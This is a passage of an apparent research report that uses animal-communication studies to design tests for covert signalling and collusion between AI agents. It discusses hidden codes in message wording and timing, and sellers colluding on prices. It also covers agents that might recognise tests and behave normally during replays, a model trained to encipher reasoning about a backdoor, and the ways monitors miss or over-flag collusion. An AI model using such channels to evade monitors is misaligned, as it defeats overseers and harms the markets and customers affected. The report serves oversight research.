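Ethologists disagree about what makes a behaviour a signal. *A primer on information and influence in animal communication* (Stegmann, 2013) contrasts definitions that mention information with those that do not. In 1974 Daniel Otte defined signals as traits that natural selection shaped or maintained because they convey information to other organisms. John Maynard Smith and David Harper left information out of their 2003 definition, which Scott-Phillips modified slightly in 2008. These two later definitions require both the signal and the receivers' response to have evolved. Scott-Phillips argued that any account based on information depends on a definition of this kind.

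A single behaviour can be a signal in one respect and a cue in another. Rattlesnakes probably evolved their rattle to warn off predators, which makes it a signal. The speed of the rattle is a cue to the snake's temperature, because warm snakes rattle faster than cold ones. California ground squirrels become more vigilant when they hear the rattle of a warm snake, which is more agile and therefore more dangerous. An agent's messages could likewise be an approved signal while the time it takes to write them is an unintended cue. Investigators therefore need to specify which feature of a behaviour they think is the signal.

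In 2009 Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan objected to treating signals as carriers of information. In *Redefining animal signaling*, Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) complain that biologists rarely define this information. They say researchers assume that a behaviour is a signal and conclude that it must transmit information, so no observation could prove them wrong. Biologists often appeal to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, on which mutual information is based. But that theory measures only statistical relationships between events, and Owren and colleagues argue that biologists use it to make unjustified claims about meaning.

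They propose defining signalling as the use of specialised behaviour or body features, typical of a species, to influence another individual. The receiver's response need not have evolved for that purpose. For example, male túngara frogs can add a "chuck" to their mating call, which makes it more attractive to females. Females of some related species also prefer calls with chucks, although their own males never make them, so the preference probably came first. Under Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, the chuck would not strictly have been a signal until the females' response had evolved to suit it. Under the new definition, it was a signal from the start. The new definition also counts a blow that one monkey lands on another to drive it away as a signal.

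Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010), in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, reply that information is well defined as a reduction in the receiver's uncertainty. They also argue that a sound's direct effect on the nervous system cannot explain how animals respond. Diana monkeys normally give their own leopard alarm when they hear a leopard growl. They don't give it if they have just heard another Diana monkey's leopard alarm from the same place, but they still do if they have heard its eagle alarm. The growl and the leopard alarm sound very different, yet monkeys that have heard the alarm respond to the growl as if they already knew about the leopard.

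Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, sees the two positions as different perspectives on the same process. He finds it useful to think about influence when sender and receiver have conflicting interests, and about information when their interests coincide. Someone monitoring AI agents can largely set the dispute aside, because both sides accept that researchers can measure correlations and changes in a receiver's behaviour. However, the influence-based definition covers a case that the others could exclude. One agent might learn to write text that exploits a flaw in another model, even though the second model was never trained to respond to it. An operator would want to know about this whether or not it counts as a signal.

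### Alarm calls without a predator

Vervet monkeys in Kenya's Amboseli National Park give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They climb trees when there is a leopard and look down when there is a snake. Observation alone cannot show that they are responding to the calls, because they may have seen the predator themselves or copied a neighbour that had.

Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler separated these possibilities in 1980 with a playback experiment. They hid a loudspeaker near the monkeys, waited until no predator was present, and played a recorded alarm. They filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and ten seconds after the call. They ran 88 trials on three wild groups. The table covers the trials in which the monkeys were on the ground. It gives the number of trials in which at least one monkey spent longer on a response after the call than before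 it.

| Recorded alarm | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Snake alarms had the clearest effect, making monkeys look down significantly more often than leopard or eagle alarms did. Leopard alarms sent monkeys into trees significantly more often than snake alarms did, but the difference between leopard and eagle alarms fell just short of statistical significance. The calls therefore changed how likely each response was but did not determine what the monkeys would do.

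The three kinds of call also differed in length and loudness, so the monkeys might have been responding to how frightened the caller sounded. The researchers made long and short versions of each kind and ran a second set of trials with the loudness equalised, but the differences in response remained. To keep the monkeys from getting used to the recordings, the researchers never played the same one twice to a group within 24 hours. They also waited at least 15 minutes after any natural alarm nearby before playing a recording.

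The experiment was strong evidence that vervets act on the calls alone, but much weaker evidence about why the callers call. Owren and colleagues point out that infant vervets give recognisable alarms before they know how to respond to them, and that primates show little sign of calling to inform others. They suggest that the calls began as startling, emotional sounds, and that listeners learned what tended to follow each one.

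Later work has made the calls look less like words. Fischer (2020), in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, describes a reanalysis of the original recordings in which a statistical classifier matched 98.7% of females' alarm calls to the right predator. When the researchers added similar calls that females make during fights, the classifier's accuracy fell to 71.4%. The calls had seemed more specific than they were because the original comparison left out other situations in which monkeys make similar sounds. An investigator who compares an agent's pauses across only two kinds of file could likewise overestimate how specific the pauses are.

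Fischer also describes an experiment in which researchers flew a drone over West African green monkeys, relatives of the vervets. The monkeys gave calls much like the vervets' eagle alarms, although the team had not previously seen them give alarms to birds of prey. Monkeys that later heard a recording of the drone scanned the sky. These results suggest that the calls are largely innate but that monkeys can quickly learn what a new sound means. A receiver's skill at interpreting a behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the sender produces it as a message.

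### The honeybee dispute

A saucer of honey left outdoors may go unnoticed for days, but soon after one bee finds it, many more arrive. People have inferred since at least Aristotle's time that the first bee somehow recruits the others (Visscher, 2003, *Dance Language*). Karl von Frisch found that a successful forager performs a "waggle dance" on the vertical comb inside the dark hive. The angle between her waggling run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun. If the food is 30 degrees to the right of the sun, she waggles 30 degrees to the right of vertical. The farther away the food is, the longer she waggles.

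An observer with a protractor and a stopwatch can work out roughly where food is from a bee's dance. Beecher cites two estimates of how much the dance reveals about distance and direction, 7.4 bits and 14.9 bits. Neither estimate shows that other bees use this information, and in the late 1960s Adrian Wenner and his colleagues argued that they don't. In Wenner's account, the dance might prompt bees to leave the hive, but they then find the food by following the smell they noticed on the dancer.

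In one experiment, Wenner's team set up three feeding sites in a line, each 200 metres from the hive and about 150 metres from the next. Foragers had learned to collect scented food at the two outer sites. The team then gave them unscented food there and put the scent at the middle site, which no forager was visiting. Most recruits went to the middle site. If they had followed the dances, they should have gone to the outer ones.

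As Stegmann points out, both sides agreed that the dance indicated the location. They disagreed only about whether recruits used it. In the terms used for artificial agents, there was positive signalling but no agreed evidence of positive listening. *How Animals Communicate* objects that Wenner's side could not explain why bees would perform such an accurate dance if it guided nobody. That argument is reasonable for an elaborate behaviour that evolved, but it would be weaker for trained agents, since the networks in Lowe and colleagues' games sent informative messages that had no effect on the other player.

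Von Frisch's experiments could not settle the matter. He counted recruits arriving at different places and found that most came to places near the one the dancers had visited. But the dancers might have left a smell there, or the recruits might have followed other bees. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* notes that he and his co-workers lacked the methods to exclude odour completely.

In 1975 James Gould made honeybees' dances point recruits to a place the dancers had never been. Bees normally measure the angle of the dance from vertical, but if a bright lamp shines into the hive, they treat it as the sun and measure from the lamp. Gould painted over the dancers' ocelli, three small eyes on top of the head that make a bee more sensitive to light. The painted dancers ignored the lamp and danced relative to vertical, while the unpainted recruits measured the angle from the lamp.

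Suppose the food is 30 degrees to the right of the sun, and the lamp is 60 degrees to the left of vertical. A painted dancer waggles 30 degrees to the right of vertical, which is 90 degrees to the right of the lamp. If recruits read the dance, they should search 90 degrees to the right of the sun, which is 60 degrees to the right of the real food. If they rely on the smell of the place the dancer visited, moving the lamp should not change where they search.

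The recruits went mainly where the misread dance pointed, and when Gould moved the lamp, they changed direction accordingly. The dancers had not been to these places, so they could not have left a smell there. The Spectator (1975) reported that the result made it "quite inescapable" that bees communicate by dancing. The design was persuasive because the dance and smell explanations predicted different destinations, and Gould could choose the destination without changing where the dancers fed.

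Even so, Gould could see only where recruits arrived. Thirty years later, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, attached tiny radar transponders to bees that had watched a dance and tracked their flights. Recruits released at the hive flew to the general area of the feeder and then searched. The team also carried some recruits up to 250 metres from the hive before releasing them. According to *Bees equipped with radar solve waggle dance controversy* (2005), these bees flew in the direction that would have led from the hive to the food, and so missed it. Bees following the smell of the food should have corrected for the move.

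The dance did not lead most of the bees all the way to the feeder. *Bees as Biosensors*, a review that argues researchers undervalue searching by scent, notes that only two of 19 tracked bees found it. The others searched up to 200 metres away from it, for as long as 20 minutes. This searching also explains why recruits took far longer to arrive than a direct flight would have required, a delay that had supported Wenner's view.

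Von Frisch had himself shown that smell also helps to recruit bees, and *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025) describes recruits as probably combining the dance with scents, contact with other bees and their own knowledge of the area. When food has a strong and familiar smell, as in Wenner's experiment, the smell may influence recruits more than the dance does. Wenner's recruits did follow scent, but he was wrong to conclude from this that bees do not use the dance.

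Researchers later built a robot that danced in the hive to indicate a location they had chosen. Live bees followed the dance, and radar showed that they adjusted their flights to that location. The robot had never visited any food, so the researchers could control the message completely.

*Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures* (Wang, Mach and colleagues, 2025) reports that bees recruited by a dance expect to encounter prominent landscape features that the dancer passed. An observer who has decoded the angle and duration of a dance may therefore underestimate what a bee with local knowledge can learn from it. A monitor could likewise underestimate what a message between agents conveys if the receiver knows things that the monitor does not.

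### Errors that ethologists learned to avoid

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his findings in 1907, varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was usually right when both were true, but did badly otherwise. Questioners tensed as Hans tapped and relaxed slightly when he reached the right number, and he had learned to stop at that moment.

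Hans's owner did not know he was giving the answers away, so his movements were cues, not signals. Pfungst could not stop making similar movements even after he understood what was happening, so asking honest people to be careful would not have solved the problem. The solution was to ensure that the questioner did not know the answer.

Someone testing AI agents could leak a secret just as easily, for example through a file name or by always presenting the secret values in the same order. The receiver might then get the right answer without using the suspected signal. To guard against this, the program that runs the receiver should have no access to the secret until the receiver has answered.

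Researchers' expectations can also bias how they record the results. Someone who has just heard a leopard alarm may be more likely to count an ambiguous movement as the start of a climb. One remedy is to film the animals and have someone score the film without hearing the call. For logs of AI agents, the person or model judging whether a receiver changed its plan should not know which message the receiver got.

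In 1989, Donald Kroodsma drew attention to another mistake, called pseudoreplication. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether birds respond more strongly to songs from their own area than to foreign songs. She plays one local recording and one foreign recording to 20 birds, and nearly all respond more to the local one. That is good evidence about those two recordings, but the foreign bird may have been unusually weak, or the recording poor. The mistake is to treat the 20 responses as 20 independent tests of a claim about local and foreign songs in general, when she has only one example of each.

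A standard formula shows how much repeated trials are worth. If *n* trials come in sets of *m* that share a recording, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same set, the number of independent trials they are equivalent to is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If an experiment plays each of five recordings 20 times, and the results of trials with the same recording have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size of the 100 trials is about 9.5. If trials with the same recording always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be five, and playing those recordings more times would not raise it.

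Ethologists now use several recordings of each kind of sound. *A non-human primate combinatorial system for long-distance communication* (2024) used four versions of an eagle's shriek and four of a leopard's growl. In *Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys* (2025), 30 males each heard two kinds of alarm, recorded from different callers. The vervet team had already limited repetition in 1980 by using nearly every call only once. But all their trials came from three groups, which limits how confidently anyone can generalise the results to other vervets.

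The same caution applies to Dineen and colleagues' finding that the receiver followed a substituted summary in all 160 decisions, because those decisions came from ten games. If the decisions were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 2%. If each game counts as a single case, up to about 26% of other pairs might fail. The result is still convincing for the ten pairs tested.

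Ethologists also learned that a successful signal can hide the correlation that would reveal it. Early studies of hermit crabs found that threat displays were poor predictors of attack, which seemed to show that the displays did not reveal the crabs' intentions. Stegmann reports a later explanation, from Mark Laidre's 2009 study, that a crab has no need to attack if its rival retreats. It is therefore more useful to test whether displays predict attacks in cases where the rival stayed. Similarly, if one agent warns another that a monitor is about to check its work, and the second agent then behaves well, the log may contain no misconduct to connect with the warning.

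### What carries over to AI agents

Researchers have much more control over an AI agent than over a monkey. They can often save its state and restore it before every trial, so that each message reaches an identical receiver that has not become used to the test. The snub-nosed monkey team had to wait at least five days before playing the same kind of call to a male again. Exact copies remove differences between individuals, but they also tempt researchers into pseudoreplication, which here means counting a thousand reruns of one saved agent as independent evidence when they test only one agent in one situation.

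AI agents may also recognise a test. Fischer recalls a colleague saying that the vervet recordings sounded like a monkey in a tin can, but the vervets still responded to them. An agent might notice that a message was out of place or that a task looked artificial. If it had reason to hide a channel, it could ignore the signal until the test was over, whereas Gould's bees had no reason to hide their response. A failure to respond is therefore weaker evidence against signalling in agents than in animals, but a response that follows the substituted message is still strong evidence that the receiver uses it.

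Findings about animals also stay valid for longer than findings about AI agents. East African vervets and West African green monkeys still give very similar alarm calls, although Fischer puts their last common ancestor at around 2.1 million years ago. A pair of AI agents can develop a private convention in a few dozen rounds, and another pair of the same models may settle on a different one. A test of one pair may therefore reveal little about another pair, or about the same pair after more practice.

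Evidence of a behaviour's function is the hardest kind to carry over from animals to AI agents. Ethologists can compare related species to work out the order in which traits appeared, as they did with the frogs' chucks. Agents have no evolutionary history of this kind, so investigators have to look at their training instead.

Training records may in some ways be better evidence than anything a biologist has. A developer who saved copies of the agents at regular intervals could check whether the sender's pauses became more informative only after the receiver had begun to respond to them. That order would suggest that a cue had become a signal, but it would not be conclusive, because rewarding a whole run strengthens whatever the agent did in it, including habits that contributed nothing to the reward.

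A stronger test would be to train the agents again from the same starting point while preventing the receiver from measuring the pause. If the link between pause and secret still developed over several runs, it probably did not depend on the receiver. If it developed only when the receiver could measure the pause, that would be good evidence that training had favoured the link for its effect on the receiver. Biologists can seldom rerun evolution this way. AI researchers can repeat training, although doing so could be extremely expensive for a large model.

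Neither approach would explain a signal that agents devised during a single task. In Dineen and colleagues' games, Sol agents learned to signal from their record of earlier rounds, with no further training. The relevant history of such a signal is the agents' exchanges and whatever reasoning led to them, and saved copies from training might contain no trace of it.

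## Tests that change the message and watch the receiver

If investigators have a record of what an AI agent saw before a decision, they can run a test like a playback experiment. They change the sender's message, keep everything else the same, and run the decision again. If the agent's choices change more than they would by chance, the message influenced them. But agents also respond to ordinary messages, so a test for covert signals has to show that the receiver found something in the message that other readers would miss.

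### Informative messages that nobody used

In 2019, Lowe and colleagues investigated why their trained agents sent informative messages that the other player ignored. They trained more agents in the same way, but replaced every message with a random one before the other player saw it. The senders' original messages still predicted their next moves about as well as before. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and move was 0.198 with the replacement and 0.202 without it.

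This happened because each agent used one network to choose both its move and its message, and that network had learned to group situations by the move they called for. Messages tended to differ between these groups even if the agent had never learned what to send. When the researchers gave messages a separate network, the mutual information fell to 0.028. A language model also chooses its words and actions with the same network, so its wording might reveal its plans even if no one is reading it.

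One agent's message and another agent's action may be linked only because both depend on something else, such as a document that both agents have read. To rule this out, the investigator has to choose the message and watch whether the receiver's action changes with it.

### Measuring influence

Lowe and colleagues call their measure the causal influence of communication. The investigator takes one situation *s*, inserts each message *m* that the sender might have sent, and records how often the receiver takes each action *a*. The influence is

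CIC = average over *s* of Σ p(m|s) p(a|s,m) log₂ [ p(a|s,m) / p(a|s) ],

where the sum runs over all messages and actions. Here p(m|s) is how often the sender would send the message, p(a|s,m) is how often the receiver takes the action after getting it, and p(a|s) is the average of that figure over all the messages. This is mutual information again, but calculated within each situation and from messages that the investigator inserted.

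Suppose one agent approves or refuses a loan after another agent makes either a long or a short pause, with equal probability. For one application, the deciding agent refuses 80% of the time after a long pause and 20% after a short one, or 50% on average. The pause's influence on the decision is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. For another application, the deciding agent might react the opposite way. The influence would again be about 0.28 bits, but the two reactions could cancel out in a log of all applications, as the replies did in the game whose payoffs changed at random.

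In Lowe and colleagues' games, changing the message almost never affected the other player's move. The message's influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The researchers could hold everything else constant because their agents had no memory of earlier rounds. If agents have a memory, the investigator must hold it constant too.

The measure covers only the receiver's next action, so it would miss a message whose effect comes later. Trying every message is also impossible when a message can be a whole paragraph. Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a sample of messages the sender might plausibly have sent and tracking the receiver for several steps.

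Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to actions as well as messages. They measure one agent's influence on another at a given moment as

D( p(a_j | a_k, s) ‖ p(a_j | s) ),

where D is relative entropy, the quantity Cachin used to measure hiding. The first distribution describes what agent *j* is likely to do after agent *k*'s actual action, and the second averages over everything *k* might have done instead. Averaged over *k*'s possible actions, this influence equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

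The researchers rewarded some agents for having this influence. In one game, agents collected apples but could see only part of the map. An agent that earned the reward learned to move only when it was chasing an apple. Another agent, which could not see the apple, changed its plans when the first one moved. The reward for influencing others had turned movement into a yes-or-no signal, which a monitor that logged only messages would have missed.

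When the agents had a message channel, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, because listeners responded only when a message was useful to them. A monitor that reruns a few randomly chosen decisions could therefore miss a working channel. It would do better to start with decisions where the information mattered most.

An investigator who cannot rerun the receiver might be able to predict its reactions instead. Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a model of the other agents, trained on their past actions, and used it to estimate what the others would have done had that agent acted differently. They warn that errors in these models make the estimates of influence noisy.

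### What to put in the message's place

The simplest intervention is to delete the message. However, neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input, and Lowe and colleagues warn that an agent may do badly without its usual messages even if those messages contained nothing useful. Replacing the message with a realistic one written for another case avoids much of this problem. Dineen and colleagues used such swaps to show that their receiver was following the sender's wording.

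In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) show how much the choice of replacement for a message can matter. They studied language models that pass each other internal states instead of text, and compared a receiver's accuracy when it got the correct message, a message about a different problem, or no message.

On school-level maths problems, messages about the problem being solved lowered the Qwen3-4B model's accuracy by one percentage point, while messages about a different problem lowered it by 6.2 points. The content of the messages therefore made a difference of 5.2 points, which a comparison of accuracy with and without messages would have missed. On harder maths problems, messages about the problem raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points and messages about a different problem raised it by 8.3, so more than half of the benefit didn't depend on what the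 sender had worked out about the problem. The tests used only 100 school-level and 60 harder problems, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) also swapped messages made of internal states. They gave each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time without messages, 80.8% with the correct messages and 46.8% with messages from a different question. If the messages had helped only by giving the receiver more computation, the wrong ones should not have lowered its accuracy so much.

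In a simpler task, the researchers changed a fact that only the sender could see. The receiver then changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%. This shows that investigators can establish that a receiver uses a message even when they cannot read the message themselves. The researchers had trained this channel deliberately, so the result does not show that agents would develop one on their own.

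### The steganographic gap

Any competent agent will act on a clear instruction, so a response to a message does not prove that it contained anything hidden. The steganographic gap that Anwar and colleagues propose allows for this. It is the benefit the receiver gets from a message minus the benefit that a trusted outsider of similar ability gets:

gap = [ U_R(with message) − U_R(without) ] − [ U_O(with message) − U_O(without) ].

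U_R is the best average score the receiver can achieve on a task the auditor chooses, and U_O is the best the outsider can achieve. The score might be the share of correct answers.

Suppose an auditor asks the receiver and the outsider to predict which customers have missed a payment. Seeing another agent's messages raises the receiver's accuracy from 55% to 90%, a gain of 35 percentage points, and the outsider's from 60% to 67%, a gain of seven. Dividing the 28-point difference between these gains by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.8, which means the outsider gained 80% less than the receiver. Measuring gains rather than final scores keeps the outsider's higher starting accuracy from distorting the result.

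Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that wrote out their reasoning and then used it to answer a question. Each model was therefore both sender and receiver, and the researchers did not test two separate agents. They created the hidden content themselves because models had limited ability to hide their reasoning.

In the first test, the receiver got readable reasoning and the outsider got a copy in which a simple cipher had scrambled some of the words. The normalised gap rose steadily from 0, when the outsider could read everything, to 1, when the cipher covered every word. The next test used models trained to track a series of coin flips using code words. The gap was about 0 when the receiver and outsider were the same model, and 0.92 when the outsider had learned none of the receiver's code words.

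In a more realistic test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write enciphered reasoning about a program with a backdoor. The auditor had to recover the secret input that would activate the backdoor. The gap widened as they increased the number of training examples from 2,000 to 6,000. The measure therefore works as it should when researchers know a code exists, but these tests provide little evidence of how often it would raise a false alarm on ordinary agents.

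The result also depends on the auditor's question. The cipher scrambled letters but left digits unchanged, so the outsider could still use the numbers to predict the answer to a maths problem, and the gap stayed near zero. But when the task was to detect remarks in the reasoning about being under evaluation, the gap rose sharply as the cipher covered more words. An auditor who asked only about the maths would have missed those remarks. Anwar and colleagues recommend testing a range of questions based on specific threats, but auditors must then anticipate what agents might hide and know the right answers.

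The choice of outsider also affects the gap. A smaller model sometimes made the gap negative by benefiting more than the receiver from lightly scrambled reasoning, because it had more to gain from any help. An outsider can produce a positive gap just by being less capable, even if nobody has hidden anything. The researchers suggest trying several outsiders, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

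When outsiders in the coin-flip test had more time to think, they sometimes worked out the code words, and the gap shrank. The messages still contained a hidden code, but the auditor now had a model that could read it.

A hidden criterion produces no gap in accuracy between the trained and original models if any reader can detect it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then make a decision from its summary. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant was accepted. The model was penalised for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants positively. Using its summaries, both the trained model and the original version predicted the decisions with 88% accuracy. The gap was therefore not positive, even though the summaries were steering decisions in a way a lender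 would want to know about.

Even one hidden bit can produce a large steganographic gap if it greatly improves the receiver's decisions, as a bit about a missed payment might. This gives the test an advantage over statistical tests of the messages. The auditor can also repeat it on many cases instead of waiting for the agents to signal again.

The test works only if the auditor can show the same message to the receiver and the outsider, evaluate their responses safely, and see the effect before the test ends. A receiver could pass by storing the message for later use or by deliberately doing badly. Anwar and colleagues argue that ignoring useful text would look suspicious, so the receiver would have to benefit about as much as the outsider. The receiver would find it hard to judge how much that is if the auditor keeps the outsider's identity secret.

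### The partner and outsider test

The steganographic gap compares how well agents can do on a task the auditor sets. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) instead compares what agents do in the receiver's own job, so the auditor doesn't need to know the secret or the right answer. The test assumes that a code lies in a message's wording, so rewording the message should affect an agent that knows the code more than one that doesn't.

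1. The investigator takes a logged decision that followed a message from the suspected sender, and retrieves the full prompt that its partner received.
2. A separate model rewords the message while keeping its meaning. It never sees the secret.
3. The investigator runs the partner several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one.
4. The investigator does the same with an outsider. This is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
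5. For each agent, the investigator measures how much its choices changed and subtracts the change expected from chance. The result of the test is the partner's figure minus the outsider's.

The change is the total variation distance between the two sets of choices,

TV(p,q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of runs in which the agent took action *a* with each version of the message. The distance is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if the two sets have no action in common.

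Suppose the partner keeps its price unchanged in all five runs with the original message. With the reworded message, it keeps the price once and lowers it four times. The distance is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. If a second set of five runs with the original message differs from the first by 0.2, the corrected figure is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the outsider's corrected figure is 0, the gap between partner and outsider is 0.6.

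Denamganaï tried the test in simulated markets where three sellers and three buyers, all running DeepSeek v4-flash, traded for ten hours. Each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. In some markets, two sellers had a private code in which one used a superficial feature of its wording to tell the other whether to keep or lower its price. A script wrote the signalling seller's messages, so the coded feature varied independently of their meaning.

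The test had five conditions with ten markets each. In the fifth, the sender used the code and also stated an intention in plain words. The stated intention sometimes agreed with the code and sometimes contradicted it, and the table reports those cases separately. For comparison, a monitor running Claude Haiku 5.5 read either the sender's messages or all the sellers' messages and judged whether there was collusion in the market.

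| Condition | Gap between partner and outsider | 95% interval | Markets flagged from sender's messages | Markets flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intentions | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
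| Shared reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intentions that agree | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intentions that conflict | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | Same ten markets | Same ten markets |

The gap was large wherever there was a code and close to zero or slightly negative elsewhere. Each figure comes from 40 replayed decisions, and the intervals account for correlation between decisions in the same market. In an earlier analysis with a slightly different outsider, the partner's figure in the markets with only a shared reward and a code was 0.62 and the outsider's was 0.00, so the whole gap came from the partner's response to the wording.

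A gap near zero would mean little if the outsider ignored all messages. To check whether it did, Denamganaï compared the outsider's response to the actual message with its average response to other messages the script might have sent. When the sender stated an intention openly, the difference was 0.05, with an interval from just above zero to 0.10. The outsider therefore responded to the messages, but only weakly. It may have understood them but discounted them because they came from a competitor.

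Neither monitor could tell the conditions apart. The one that read only the sender's messages answered "no" for all 50 markets. It could not have distinguished the code from neutral messages with a shared reward, because the same script wrote the messages in both conditions. It also answered "no" when the seller stated its intentions openly, apparently because one seller announcing its plans did not look like coordination.

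The monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nearly all the markets, including nine of the ten without collusion, and never identified the colluding pair. Sellers in the markets without collusion had talked openly about minimum prices without being told to collude. A regulator might have wanted to know about that, so the alarms were not entirely groundless.

Checks on the method were mostly reassuring. When Denamganaï reran the partner's original prompts, the partner's most frequent choice matched the logged one in 84% of cases in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. A model judged that at least 94% of the reworded messages had kept their meaning. However, the same model had done the rewording, and it had only narrowly passed a test of recognising messages with the same meaning.

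### Codes and collusion that the test would miss

The partner and outsider test cannot detect a code carried by a message's meaning rather than its wording. For example, a seller could signal through its choice of topic, which a good paraphrase would preserve. Substituting a message with a different meaning could reveal that the partner responds to such a code. But an outsider might also respond to the new meaning for ordinary reasons, so the comparison would be harder to interpret.

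Agents can also collude without sending each other information. In the markets with a shared reward and neutral messages, the two sellers had a reason to keep prices high, but their messages contained no code. Neither the test nor the monitor of the sender's messages could detect this collusion. The monitor that read all the messages flagged all of these markets, but it also flagged nearly all the innocent ones. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the prices or the agents' instructions.

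The test would also miss a convention that the outsider already shares. The outsider runs the same model as the partner, and in Dineen and colleagues' experiments, separate copies of GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes settled on the same code before exchanging any messages. The outsider and the partner would then both respond to the wording, and the difference between their responses would shrink. Denamganaï proposes adding an outsider from another company. That might expose a convention built into the partner's model, but differences in ability between the models could affect the result, as they do with the steganographic gap.

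The measure could also give a false positive. Agents that often work together may develop harmless shorthand that an outsider does not understand. Rewording it could change the partner's behaviour but not the outsider's, which would produce a large gap. Denamganaï has not yet tested this case and presents the measure as evidence of a private channel, not of collusion.

The agents in the market had no reason to expect the test. Agents that expected it could check whether a message was genuine before acting on it, or behave normally whenever they suspected a replay. The researcher also gave the two sellers their code, which relied on a feature that rewording nearly always destroyed. A code that agents developed themselves might be harder to remove. Because the test changes only the latest message, it could also miss information spread over several earlier ones.

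To run these tests, the investigator needs the receiver's full prompts and a way to rerun its model. A company that operates both agents should have these if it keeps good logs. But if the agents belong to competing companies, neither may be able to test the other's agent. A regulator with only the agents' messages could not run the test.

### Pauses, shared resources and traces

No published study appears to have applied the partner and outsider test to timing, the use of shared resources or traces in a shared environment. Gazzaev and colleagues varied when agents exchanged their hidden states. On the science questions, agents reached 87.8% accuracy with one late exchange and 80.8% with four exchanges along the way. Timing affected how useful the information was, but the information was in the hidden states, and the experiment did not test whether a receiver could learn anything from the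 delay.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on environmental traces. Four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a place to save notes. The instructions described this place as each agent's own workspace, but all four shared it. Two of the agents had complementary halves of one calculation, so neither could finish without the other's result. Their instructions did not mention other agents.

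With GPT-6 Astra, both agents answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs of one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 runs of another, which a second researcher built independently. When the researchers gave each agent a private workspace and changed nothing else, the pair never succeeded in either version, so success depended on access to the other agent's notes.

Whether agents read each other's notes also depended on how often they checked the workspace. When the researchers removed an instruction to check it again before submitting, the number of runs in which any agent read another's note fell from 50 to 1 in both versions. The notes were still there, but the agents had looked only once, before anyone had written anything.

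These results are strong evidence that the agents used the notes, but not that they wrote them for each other. In one run, an agent explained that it was saving a result because the other half of its calculation was missing. By the biologists' definition, that note looks more like a cue than a signal. Counting how often agents read each other's notes would also have been misleading, because the count would have included accidental reads. In the same run, two agents with unrelated tasks gave their notes the same name, so one overwrote the other's. The agent that read the wrong number recognised the mistake and submitted its own answer. The experiment used readable notes and did not compare a partner with an outsider, so it did not test for a hidden code.

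An investigator could adapt the partner and outsider test to a pause if the receiver learned about it from a timestamp in its prompt. A pause can't be reworded, but the investigator could replace it with one the sender had made over a similar file with no missed payment. The outsider would see the same timestamps without the pair's private history. If the receiver instead measures delays on a shared processor, the investigator would have to recreate the load on a live machine, rather than just replay the prompt, and let both the receiver and the outsider measure the delays.

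## Reading collusion from models' internal activity

An activation probe can score every message as an agent writes it, using the numbers the agent's model computes internally. Unlike replaying a decision, this doesn't require an investigator to know which decision to examine or which sender to suspect. In published tests, probes have separated colluding groups from innocent ones almost perfectly. Later experiments showed that much of this success came from detecting that someone had told the agents to collude.

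### How a probe scores agents

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer before choosing the next token. In the model Qwen3-32B, the list has 5,120 numbers. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on these numbers as follows:

1. They ran group discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to collude, and recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages.
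2. They rescaled each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. They labelled each agent as a colluder or honest, and used logistic regression to find the weights that best separated the two groups.
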